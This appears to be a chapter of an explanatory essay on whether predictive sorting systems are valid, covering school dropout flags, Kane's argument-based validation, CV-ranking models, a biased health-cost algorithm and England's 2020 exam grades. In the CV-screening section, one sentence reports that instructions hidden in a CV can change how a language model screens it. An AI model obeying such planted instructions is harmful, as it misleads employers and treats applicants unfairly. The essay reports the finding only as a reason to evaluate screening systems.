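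The best predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge were poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, they scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people, but they think it goes too far to call life outcomes inherently unpredictable. The data covered few families relative to the 12,942 features recorded about them. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found causes that the survey had missed, such as a girl whose grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from outside her immediate family. Some outcomes are also easier to predict, and a model of hourly wages among people in their forties scored 0.53 on the same scale.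 An agency that plans to sort teenagers by their predicted life outcomes should still take the Challenge's results as a warning, even if nobody has tested its own model.

Acting on a score needs still more support. Following Kane, they list three conditions for a decision rule: it must reflect the action's benefits and drawbacks, be fair across groups, and have no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with alternative rules. They consider these consequences essential to a validity analysis, but keep the interpretation of a score separate from its use. The held-out method gives no evidence about the action's benefits, because the labels record what happened to past pupils, not what a new intervention would change.

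### The same flag with different consequences

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pupils will drop out if nobody intervenes, and that a school can choose between three models.

| | Pupils flagged | Flagged who would drop out | Flagged who would graduate | Dropouts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Model B | 200 | 80 | 120 | 20 | 86% |
| Model C | 200 | 60 | 140 | 40 | 82% |

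Model A predicts that every pupil will graduate, so it is right about the 900 who will. It is the most accurate model, even though it can't identify any pupil who won't graduate.

If flagged pupils get tutoring, B is the better choice. B correctly flags 80 pupils who would otherwise leave school. If tutoring keeps one in four of them there, B keeps 20 pupils in school and A keeps none, while the 120 pupils whom B flags wrongly lose a few afternoons and may learn something. But if a selective school uses the flags to exclude pupils it expects to fail, B may be worse than A. The 120 lose places in which they would have succeeded, and the other 80 lose any chance they had of succeeding.

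The choice between A and B depends on g, the average gain from a flag to a pupil who would otherwise drop out, and h, the average harm to one who would have graduated anyway. Counting only the flagged pupils, B is better if 80g is greater than 120h, or g is more than one and a half times h. Comparing the systems by accuracy in effect treats g and h as equal, and so favours A. If flagged pupils are tutored, h is close to zero and B is clearly better. If they are excluded, g may be negative, and B could then be justified only by benefits to someone else, such as the pupils who get the vacant places.

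A benchmark can partly deal with this by using a metric that penalises missed dropouts more heavily than false alarms, once somebody has decided what a flag will lead to. But no such weighting would favour C over B, because B finds more of the dropouts and raises fewer false alarms. C may still be the better model for assigning tutors. Suppose that many of the pupils B finds are about to move to another city, while most of those C finds are falling behind in class. If tutoring keeps 30 of C's 60 in school but only 20 of B's 80, the school should choose C, but it can learn this only by finding out whom tutoring helps. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the same contrast between moving away and falling behind to show why a good prediction need not lead to a good decision.

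### How machine-learning researchers use consequential validity

Several machine-learning researchers have used Messick's idea to describe what accuracy leaves out. They disagree about what the idea covers. Some apply it to the systems that sort people, and others to the tests that score AI systems.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) lists consequential validity as one of seven aspects of construct validity and applies it to systems that make decisions about people. Consequential validity requires an evaluator to ask how using the measurements shapes the world and whether people want to live in that world. The measurements should not be used in settings where doing so would compromise values that people wish to uphold.

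Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Its software added up a claimant's wages over a monthly period that began when she applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive too little. Messick would count this harm against validity too, because it comes from a flaw in how the system measures income. Most of the harms that Jacobs and Wallach describe come from such flaws. But their rule is broader than his, since it would also forbid using an accurate measure that compromises an important value. An evaluator who applies it has to say whose values count, and Jacobs and Wallach offer no procedure for settling that.

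Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, also write about systems that sort people, mainly in child-welfare screening and pre-trial release. They acknowledge that Messick included consequences in validity, but they call a model valid if it predicts what its designers think it predicts. They put fairness and other values in a separate category, value alignment, and stability over time in a third, reliability. This scheme is close to Cizek's position that the meaning of a score and the justification for using it need separate inquiries. A model must satisfy all three categories before an agency may use it, so a harmful system would still fail.

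Coston and her colleagues still consider some of a decision's effects when they define what a model should predict. A child-welfare agency wants to know what will happen to a child if it does not investigate. Suppose that past investigations led to services that helped some families. A model trained on how those families fared would rate similar families as low-risk, and the agency would then stop investigating the families it could help. Coston and her colleagues consider this a failure of validity because the model predicts the wrong thing. They also object to checklists that assume an agency will use the model once it has completed every item, and prefer to start by asking whether a model is appropriate at all.

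In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) treats consequential validity as a feedback loop, in which the definition of a measure changes the world it measures. She applies this to decisions made inside a system and to verdicts about it. An employer that uses past salary to measure the quality of its staff would reinforce existing pay gaps between men and women. An official who certifies a system as "fair" under a narrow definition may entrench unequal outcomes, because the label discourages people from questioning them. A certificate of accuracy could have the same effect if a school board takes it to mean that the system helps pupils.

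Later work has applied consequential validity to the evaluation of AI models themselves. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) use the term for the effects of testing generative AI. Their example is a test for text that demeans social groups. The people who label the text may burn out, groups that nobody consulted may feel excluded, and a developer who uses the results to suppress demeaning text may also suppress people's accounts of their own lives.

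Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also apply the term to benchmarks and the claims people draw from them. They ask whether focusing on mathematics-olympiad problems would lead developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning. Unlike Messick, they do not place every kind of validity under construct validity. If a benchmark score reliably predicts something useful, they accept it for that purpose even when nobody can say exactly which ability it measures. Accepting scores on this basis would be risky for a sorting system, because a school may read a useful forecast as a judgement about the pupil.

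A benchmark of dropout models could therefore pass a review of its consequences even if no one had studied the pupils the models flag. The reviewers might find that the annotators were treated well and that the benchmark does not distort research, and still not know whether a flag leads to tutoring or exclusion. The benchmark's choice of metric does affect pupils when a school buys the top-ranked model. But an evaluator who reads that a system has "consequential validity" needs to find out whether the review examined the consequences of the benchmark or of the system itself.

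### The argument against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further than asking for better evaluation. They criticise predictive optimisation itself, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about them based on that prediction. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predicted grades. The term does not cover a model trained to imitate admissions officers, because such a model copies past judgements instead of forecasting an outcome.

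Wang and colleagues found that developers typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and they raise seven objections to those promises. The action may not help the people the model picks out, the label may not match the goal, and the population may differ from the training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Errors may fall unevenly on different groups, people may have no real way to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to improve their scores. The argument is strongest where fixing one problem means giving up something that made the system attractive. An agency can explain each decision and hear appeals, but that takes staff time the system was supposed to save. A developer can run experiments to measure the effect of its decisions, but it has to wait for the results, perhaps for years, and can no longer sell a model that works as soon as a customer installs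 it.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, the main opponents of the first objection, argue that many policy problems need only a prediction, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough. Wang and her colleagues reply that they have not come across a real policy problem of this kind. The umbrella example works because everyone already knows that umbrellas keep people dry. A college cannot be as sure that a remedial course helps the students it sends there, so the reply is convincing for placement. It is less convincing when the choice is among actions whose effects earlier trials have already measured.

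*Against Predictive Optimization* tests its objections by looking for seven flaws in eight prominent systems, chosen after a search of 387 articles, reports and web pages. They include Allegheny County's screening tool and HireVue's hiring software. The paper reports at least some evidence of every flaw in every system, but in 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence is partial or circumstantial, which can mean that it comes from a similar system or from the paper's own analysis. The paper attributes this partly to secretive developers. Their secrecy is a good reason to demand disclosure, but partial evidence does not establish that every such system has all seven flaws. The eight systems were also chosen for their importance, so they may not represent the rest.

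The 2023 draft concludes that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers must show why a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. In the published version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) removed that phrase from the abstract and wrote that such systems "fail on [their] own terms", but they kept the burden of proof on developers. They ask for more justification where the stakes are high, where people cannot go elsewhere, and where a decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. By that standard, a school would need stronger evidence to exclude the flagged pupils than to tutor them.

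This burden of proof is reasonable, but there is little reason to limit it to machine learning. A fixed cut-off on a placement test also sends students to a course that may not help them. Wang and her colleagues themselves note that agencies rarely test whether traditional rules achieve their goals. They suggest several replacements for predictive systems, including simple eligibility categories and lotteries among qualified applicants. A college that replaced its model with one of these would still need to find out whether students benefited.

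### Why accuracy is still worth testing

Measuring the effect of a decision is slow and expensive, as Wang and colleagues concede, and often gives an incomplete answer. An accuracy test needs only existing records and can take an afternoon. It also lets a buyer compare models from different developers on the same people, which is harder with trials run in different schools with different tutors.

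The held-out method spread because it restrained wishful thinking. In 1966 two leading AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded much of the field, and for years researchers promised it results that they did not deliver. In the late 1980s DARPA began to require concrete tasks, shared data and scores on examples that the developers had not seen, so researchers could not choose their models' scores, however optimistic they were.

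Outsiders can use the same method to check a seller's claims. In 2017 Epic, a large American health-software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study found an AUC of only 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling that version. Discovering the problem did not require a trial of sepsis treatment. Accuracy tests can also show that a simpler model would work about as well. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137 inputs, and Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well.

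An inaccurate score rarely helps anyone. If the school chose 200 pupils at random, only about 20 would be future dropouts, and tutoring that keeps one in four future dropouts in school would keep 5, compared with 20 under model B. If the school excluded the 200 instead, it would turn away about 180 pupils who would have graduated, compared with 120 under model B. A random choice does some good when the help is good, but the school could do the same good with a lottery, without paying for a model.

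The strengths of an accuracy benchmark depend on who sets the test. A developer who cannot change the score can still choose the target, the population and the metric. Colleges use a system called Navigate to offer help to students at risk of dropping out. According to Wang and colleagues, it predicts enrolment until the next autumn at some colleges and graduation within four years at others, so a single accuracy figure would mean little. A test also does not determine how accurate a system needs to be. A study of HireVue's models reported AUCs from 0.68 to 0.81 and described anything above 0.60 as distinguishing candidates "fairly well", but gave no evidence for that threshold.

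A school can get most of the benefit of measuring accuracy by using it to reject models rather than to pick the winner. It might require that the share of flagged pupils who are future dropouts be clearly above 10 per cent, the share expected from a random choice. Models B and C would pass, at 40 and 30 per cent, and A would fail because it flags nobody. The school could then spend its money on a trial of B against C, which might detect C's ten extra pupils.

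## Writing down the claims a sorting system rests on

Before a school runs a trial of two models that predict which students will drop out, it has to decide what counts as success. It might measure graduations, attendance or staff hours saved, and a model could do well on one of these and badly on another. The school therefore needs to write down what it expects each model to do, and for whom, before any results come in.

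*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) sets out a procedure for writing such an account. Kane thought testers could learn a good deal from the validity literature about how to collect each kind of evidence, but very little about which kinds to collect. They were therefore likely to gather whatever was easiest, and they had no way to tell how much progress they had made. He compared them to the pilot in an old joke who has lost his radio and compass but tells the passengers that, thanks to a tail wind, they are making very good time. Developers are in a similar position if they keep raising held-out accuracy without settling what the score is for.

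### Kane's procedure

Kane distinguished two arguments. The first is the chain of claims that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision. He called it the interpretive argument in 1990 and later renamed it the interpretation/use argument. The second, the validity argument, is the case for believing those claims. An evaluator writes the chain first because its claims determine what evidence she needs.

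She first states the use: who decides what, about whom, and with what options. Then she lists the claims. For a college that places students by a mathematics test, they might be the following.

1. *From data to score.* A student's answers give about the same score as another version of the test would. The college needs evidence of reliability.
2. *From score to meaning.* A low score means that she lacks algebra that the college-level course requires. The college needs to compare the questions with the course and check that nothing else, such as difficult English, lowers scores.
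3. *From meaning to decision.* A student who lacks this algebra should start in the remedial course. The college needs to know whether that course teaches what she lacks, and what else it could offer her.
4. *From decision to benefit.* She will do better than if she had started in the college-level course. The college needs an estimate of the treatment effect.

Kane advised testers to concentrate on the claims that look most doubtful at the outset. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the college is 90 per cent confident in each of the first three claims and 50 per cent confident in the fourth, and that the claims are independent. Its confidence in the whole chain is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 36 per cent. Making the first claim certain through further research on reliability would raise this to only 41 per cent. A study of the remedial course that raised confidence in the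 fourth claim to 90 per cent would raise the total to 66 per cent, and a study that refuted that claim would spare the college the rest of the work. Nobody has such exact figures, but the order of priority doesn't depend on them. In practice, testers have often done the reverse. Kane cites Leonard Feldt and Robert Brennan, who noticed that researchers gave reliability far more attention than validity, partly because they could study reliability using test data alone.

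### The three criteria of 1999

The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report to the US Congress on tests that schools use for tracking, promotion and graduation, has a shorter list. Its committee applied three criteria from a 1982 Council report to judge whether a use of a test is appropriate.

Measurement validity concerns whether the test is valid for the particular purpose and measures what the pupil knows. It covers the steps from data to score and from score to meaning. Effectiveness of treatment covers the last step, whether scores lead to placements and other consequences that benefit pupils educationally.

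Attribution of cause comes between them and concerns why a pupil scored as she did. She may have been badly taught, or a language barrier or an unrelated disability may have lowered her score. This criterion partly repeats the check on meaning, but it also matters for the step from meaning to decision. Two students may both lack the algebra for a college course, one because her school never taught it and the other because he studied it for two years without understanding it. The score is accurate for both, but a remedial course that runs quickly through the standard lessons may help only the first.

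The committee held that no score, however good, can justify a bad decision. Its example was having pupils repeat a year without extra help, which research showed typically leaves them worse off.

The committee dealt separately with how tests compare with other ways of deciding, which none of the three criteria covers. Since schools will make these decisions with or without tests, the committee wanted any alternative to a test to be at least as accurate, efficient and fair. The same standard can reasonably apply to a new test or model that replaces a teacher's recommendation.

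### A worked case: ranking job applicants from their CVs

Suppose 2,000 people a year apply to an insurance company for 40 jobs handling claims. Recruiters read the CVs and invite 200 applicants to an interview and a work-sample test, in which they process a mock claim. The company now wants a language model to read each CV alongside the job description and score the CV from 0 to 100. The company would then invite the 200 applicants with the highest scores.

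The managers say the model will "find the best talent", which no result could refute. A testable version is that the model will choose which 200 applicants for this job get an interview, that the people hired will be at least as good at the job after a year as people hired the current way, and that recruiters will spend less time reading applications.

| Claim | A test that could refute it | A finding that would stop or narrow the use |
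|---|---|---|
| *Data to score:* the score depends on what the CV says about the applicant | Score the same CVs again in other file formats, layouts and wordings | Many applicants cross the cut-off although their qualifications are unchanged: stop until the supplier fixes this |
| *Score to meaning:* higher scorers are better at handling claims | Give the work-sample test to applicants from the whole range of scores, with markers who have not seen the scores | High scorers do no better: stop. The score picks out only the very weakest: use it only to put those CVs aside for a second reading |
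| *Meaning to these applicants:* this holds for every kind of applicant | Repeat the comparison for people with career breaks, foreign qualifications or no insurance experience | The score fails for one group: recruiters read that group's CVs themselves |
| *Meaning to decision:* the model's 200 are at least as good as the recruiters' 200 | Let both choose from the same applications, and interview everyone whom either chose | The model's choices do clearly worse: keep the old method |
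| *Decision to benefit:* new staff do the job as well, and recruiters save time | Compare a year's work by people hired under each method, and log the recruiters' hours | Work gets worse: stop. Nobody saves time: there is no reason to buy the model |

The second claim looks weakest, because a CV shows how people describe their work rather than how they do it. Under Kane's rule, the company would begin there. But the first test takes perhaps a day, and there is reason to expect it to find problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment by Zhao and Wei (2026), describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial systems that infer personality. With 94 participants, the results changed materially with the file format, the source of the text or the date of the test. Other studies in the review found that language models can favour application text written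 by a model of the same family, and that instructions hidden in a CV can change how a model screens it. Omissions from a CV can also cause errors. If an applicant doesn't mention a licence, the model should treat the licence as unknown, and the company can ask her.

For the second claim, agreement between the scores and the company's recruiters' past choices is weak evidence. Zhao and Wei warn that recruiters disagree with each other and may repeat old inequities. The work-sample test is better, provided that some low scorers also take it. An easier check could come first. Castleman and colleagues, whom the review also covers, gave models pairs of CVs with a known difference in qualifications and other pairs that were equal in substance. A sound model should prefer the better-qualified applicant in the first kind of pair and decline to choose in the second.

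The fourth claim requires a comparison with how the company chose applicants before. Suppose the recruiters and the model each pick 200 people, and 120 names are on both lists. Those 120 cannot show which method is better, so the result depends on the 80 that each picked alone. Interviewers see all 280 people without knowing who picked them. If 24 of the model's 80 pass and 20 of the recruiters' 80 do, the model is ahead by 4, but the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is about 11 either way, so the model's list might be somewhat worse. The company could repeat the comparison for several years, or it could stop expecting better staff and justify the model by the time it saves. At three minutes a CV, the recruiters spend 100 hours a year reading, which the company can weigh against the price of the model.

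Beating hurried recruiters is also a low standard. Zhao and Wei want new systems compared with a strong existing procedure, such as a structured interview or a work sample. A short online work sample for all 2,000 applicants might do better than either the recruiters or the model, though it would take applicants' time.

If recruiters can overrule the model, the company has to test the two together. Zhao and Wei suggest comparing recruiters alone, recruiters who see a score, recruiters who see a score with the evidence for it, and a system that passes uncertain cases to recruiters. Letting people overrule a model is not automatically a safeguard. Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 service-sector firms and found that higher rates of apparent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average.

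The last claim needs separate evidence for each benefit. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants, mostly for entry-level service jobs, to a human or an AI interviewer, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions. The AI interviews raised job offers by 12 per cent and the number of people who started work and stayed at least a month by 18 per cent. Among hires whose performance was recorded, productivity did not differ significantly. The study therefore gives some support for using AI interviews to reduce early departures, but not for using them to raise productivity. It does not support using AI to rank CVs, because the AI only conducted interviews.

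The 1999 criteria fit this case with one change. Because the employer is selecting applicants rather than placing them, it has to show a benefit to itself but not a benefit to the applicants it rejects. Attribution of cause still matters, since a low score may reflect two years spent caring for a parent.

### Listing benefits and harms in advance

The insurance company can draw up its list by considering each group affected: applicants it invites, applicants it rejects, recruiters, managers and customers. For each group, it writes down what they would gain if the claims hold and lose if one fails, how it will measure this, and what result would change its decision. Some harms are easy to foresee. The model may underrate good applicants with unusual CVs. Applicants may pay for CVs written to score well. If other insurers buy the same model, they may all reject the people it underrates.

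Writing the list before testing prevents the company from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. Suppose the model has no effect, and the company checks 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one will look like a real effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, recommend setting the standard of evidence before testing wherever feasible, with help from experts and the affected communities.

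The list should include unwanted effects. The National Research Council told policymakers to monitor both the intended and unintended consequences of high-stakes tests, for all pupils and for significant subgroups. It suggested indicators such as dropout and special education referrals. It foresaw that some parents or teachers might improperly have a child classed as disabled to get easier test conditions, which a school that tracked only test scores would miss.

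No such list can be complete. A rejected applicant may take another job or move to another town, and either would have further effects. An evaluator could examine every effect for different groups, over different periods and against different alternatives. Kane observed that the possible challenges to an interpretation are potentially infinite, and that a tester who only responds to them may end up answering whoever is loudest and most persistent. This is a problem for anyone who makes consequences part of validity, if that means finding all of them. A written list makes the task finite, because the evaluator can report once she has tested each stated claim and looked for each listed harm to the agreed standard. She may still have missed something serious, so applicants and recruiters need a way to report problems, and the company needs a date for revising the list.

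### How the record goes wrong

The simplest failure is a vague purpose. A company that states its purpose as "finding the best talent" can count almost any result as success. Kane took the strict view that a poorly defined use is not considered valid.

The way a system is used can also change after the evaluation. In the late 1990s the US government proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics to show pupils, parents and teachers how pupils were doing against national and international standards. The proposal included no decisions about individual pupils, but states and school districts would have been free to use the scores for tracking or graduation. A National Research Council committee advised against this because the tests were not designed for it. At the insurance company, a manager might start to use the CV score to set pay offers, or to reject everyone below 40 without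 reviewing their applications. People can also start to interpret a score differently even if the decision stays the same. Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer whose model predicts who will stay for a year. Managers come to describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence, although people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers elsewhere. Mukundan and colleagues want the limits of a use built into the software's interface and the staff's procedures, because writing them into technical documentation may do little to prevent such changes.

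The hardest omission to notice is a benefit that everyone assumes and nobody states. The insurance company's directors may approve the model because they believe it is fairer than recruiters, even if the seller never promised this. If that belief isn't on the list, nobody will test it. Kane's procedure is weak here, because an organisation that writes its own list can leave out whatever it cannot support. Mukundan and colleagues partly remedy this by counting the claims conveyed by an interface or a practice, as well as those in the documents. For example, software that shows low scores in red conveys a claim about whom to reject. An evaluator can therefore watch how recruiters use the scores, ask the directors why they bought the model, and add what she learns to the list.

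### Three recent formats

Mukundan and colleagues propose a record called a Validity Case. In it, the organisation states the claim behind its decision and explains whether the observations support the claim's meaning, what could undermine the claim, why the evidence applies to the people being sorted, and how much reliance it justifies. The organisation also states who must answer a challenge and which changes would require a new evaluation. The supplier provides evidence of what the system can do, and the organisation using it must justify the local decision.

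An assessor then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the organisation must reformulate or withdraw it. If the meaning is clear but the evidence is too weak, the organisation must gather more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the organisation may adopt only that use and must monitor it. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the organisation must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions. In the retention model example, the assessor would make the employer drop the word "diligence" from its guidance and its stated reasons, and would not allow automatic rejection without further evidence.

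Coston and colleagues wrote their questions for an earlier stage, when an agency is still deciding whether to use a model. Their most useful device is an imaginary oracle that can answer anything about the future. Staff at a child-welfare hotline would ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They would then compare that question with the outcomes in their records, such as whether someone calls the hotline about the child again. The insurance company would ask how well each applicant would handle claims, and find that its records cover only the people it hired. Coston and colleagues also ask the agency to state the expected benefits precisely, for example that the model would summarise records that staff have no time to read. They only outline a protocol and give no rule for which answers should end a project.

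Zhao and Wei's format is a ladder that links the unit an evaluation examined to the strongest claim the evaluation can support. The right-hand column applies the ladder to the insurance company.

| Unit | Evidence required | Strongest claim about the CV model |
|---|---|---|
| Field or document | Correct extraction, traced to the source text | It reads CVs correctly |
| Pair of applicant and job | Prediction of a defined label, with its errors | It predicts that label, such as a recruiter's approval |
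| List | Share of qualified people found, order and stability | Its shortlist contains most of the qualified applicants |
| Case | Job-related validity and differences between groups | Its score is a sound basis for choosing whom to interview |
| Trajectory (the whole workflow) | Logged actions, costs and human corrections | The process works as intended, and staff can correct it |
| Outcome | Offers, job performance and retention over time | People hired through it do well; to say that it caused this, the company also needs a design such as a randomised trial |

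This is most useful for reading a seller's evidence. In one online test that Zhao and Wei cite, a new ranking system raised a talent-search platform's click-through conversion rate by 17 per cent. They accept this as evidence of how people behave on the platform, but not of better hiring. The rungs show how much of the system a study covers, and a study on a higher rung is not necessarily better. Good results on the top rung also do not prove the claims on the rungs below. Recruiters might get good results from a poor model by correcting its mistakes, and the company would lose those results if it later removed the recruiters.

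The Validity Case is the best starting point for the insurance company because it is the only one of the three that attaches a required action to each finding. The company could put the oracle question at the start and use the ladder to check the supplier's brochure. The company would still need Kane's advice on what to test first. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that their format is an untested proposal. They want researchers to find out whether assessors reach consistent findings, whether people obtain effective remedies, and whether decisions are better than under existing forms of oversight.

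## Checking what the score measures and whose outcomes were recorded

Suppose the insurance company finds that its model gives applicants with foreign qualifications much lower scores than other applicants. The company can check four possible causes. The label may be a poor proxy for the construct, for instance if the model learned to predict which CVs recruiters approved and the recruiters distrusted foreign degrees. The score may leave out part of the construct, such as experience of handling claims abroad. Something irrelevant, such as an unfamiliar CV layout, may lower the score. Or these applicants may really know less about the job because nobody has taught them the local insurance rules. A standard application form would remove the effect of layout but not the effect of the recruiters' distrust. If the applicants haven't learned the rules, the score is right, and the company could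 offer a short course.

The company can start by giving its work-sample test to 100 applicants with foreign qualifications and 100 others, all of whom scored about 60. If 60 people in the first group pass and only 40 in the second, the score understates what people with foreign qualifications can do. If about 50 pass in each group, the score means the same for both, and the gap in scores probably reflects a real difference. Under Messick's tracing condition, harm from such a difference would not count against the score's validity. A small difference in pass rates may come from random error in the scores, because a low score is more likely to be bad luck for someone from the stronger group.

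To find the fault, the company changes one thing at a time and measures how much each change narrows the gap. It can put the same CVs into a standard layout, add the missing experience, or retrain the model on work-sample results.

The comparison works only if the second measure doesn't have the same fault as the score. Coston and colleagues describe such a check on Allegheny County's screening tool, which is trained to predict a child's removal from home. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. Caseworkers don't decide who gets injured, so hospital injuries are better evidence than another child-welfare record would be, although injury is only part of what the agency means by harm.

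Sometimes a system's documentation alone shows that its score leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach examined a model that many American school districts use to rate teachers. The model measures a teacher's effectiveness only by changes in pupils' test scores, so a teacher who persuades pupils to stay in school gets no credit for it.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

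In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced an unequal result to the algorithm's label, the outcome it was trained to predict. American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

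The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions could understate illness among people who get less care, because a doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

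The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. The score therefore predicted spending well but was a biased measure of illness, and an evaluator who checked it only against costs would have found little wrong.

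To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models on the same inputs, each to predict a different label, and examined the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

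| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all these outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of the labels on accuracy. But the share of Black patients among those ranked highest was nearly twice as large with one label as with another.

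Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose patients at random within each score band. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a test result, and in 2019 the manufacturer and the researchers were still working to put a better label into a future version.

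### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer exams, including A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to select students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had to oversee a process for estimating the grade each pupil would have earned. Teachers submitted a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that teachers put 37.7 per cent of A-level entries at grade A or above, up from 25.2 per cent in the 2019 results. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

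Ofqual did not want pupils to gain or lose by how generous their teachers were, so for most classes it set the teachers' grades aside and kept only the ranking. For each grade, it predicted the share of a school's pupils who would reach that grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p).

Here c is the share of pupils at that school who reached the grade in recent years. Based on national patterns and pupils' earlier exams, q is the share of the 2020 pupils expected to reach the grade, and p is the expected share for the school's previous pupils. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find, using whichever period had the lower proportion.

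In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had earned a B or better, q was 43.7 per cent, p was 38.3 per cent and r was 0.89. The prediction was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent. The school had 35 pupils in 2020, so those ranked 1 to 17 got a B or better and the 18th got a C. The same calculation put 96.9 per cent of the class at the lowest pass grade or above, which left the 35th pupil without a pass. A later step could change the grades of pupils near a boundary, to keep national results in line. But the pupil the teachers ranked last was likely to fail, however good her work, because 4 of the school's 89 past pupils had failed.

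This case has two of the four faults. A rank shows who is ahead but not by how much, so the calculation left out most of the evidence about a pupil's own work. It instead used other people's results, which help predict how many pupils at a school will get a B but not what a particular pupil knows.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of predictions for schools with at least 10 entries were within one grade of the real result. But Ofqual assumed in the test that the rank orders were correct, so the test gave little evidence about the step that turned a school's predicted results into grades for individuals. A pupil can also lose a university place because of an error of one grade.

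Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1 per cent, or about 281,000, were lower than the teacher's grade, including about 25,000 that were at least two grades lower. Many of these reductions must have corrected overly generous grades, but the model could not identify which pupils had received them.

Class size also affected grades. Where a school had very few pupils in a subject, there were too few past results to use, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades. Two equally good pupils could therefore get different grades because one was in a smaller class. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of this difference.

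Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), gaps between groups did not widen in any of the four UK countries, all of which had used such models. But the averages of large groups can stay stable while many individual grades are wrong, and the regulators did little checking of individual results before releasing them.

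After a public outcry, all four countries reissued grades based on what schools had submitted. In England, each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Nobody now lost a grade because of earlier pupils' results, but the change also restored the teachers' optimistic grades, and at least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were now at A or above.

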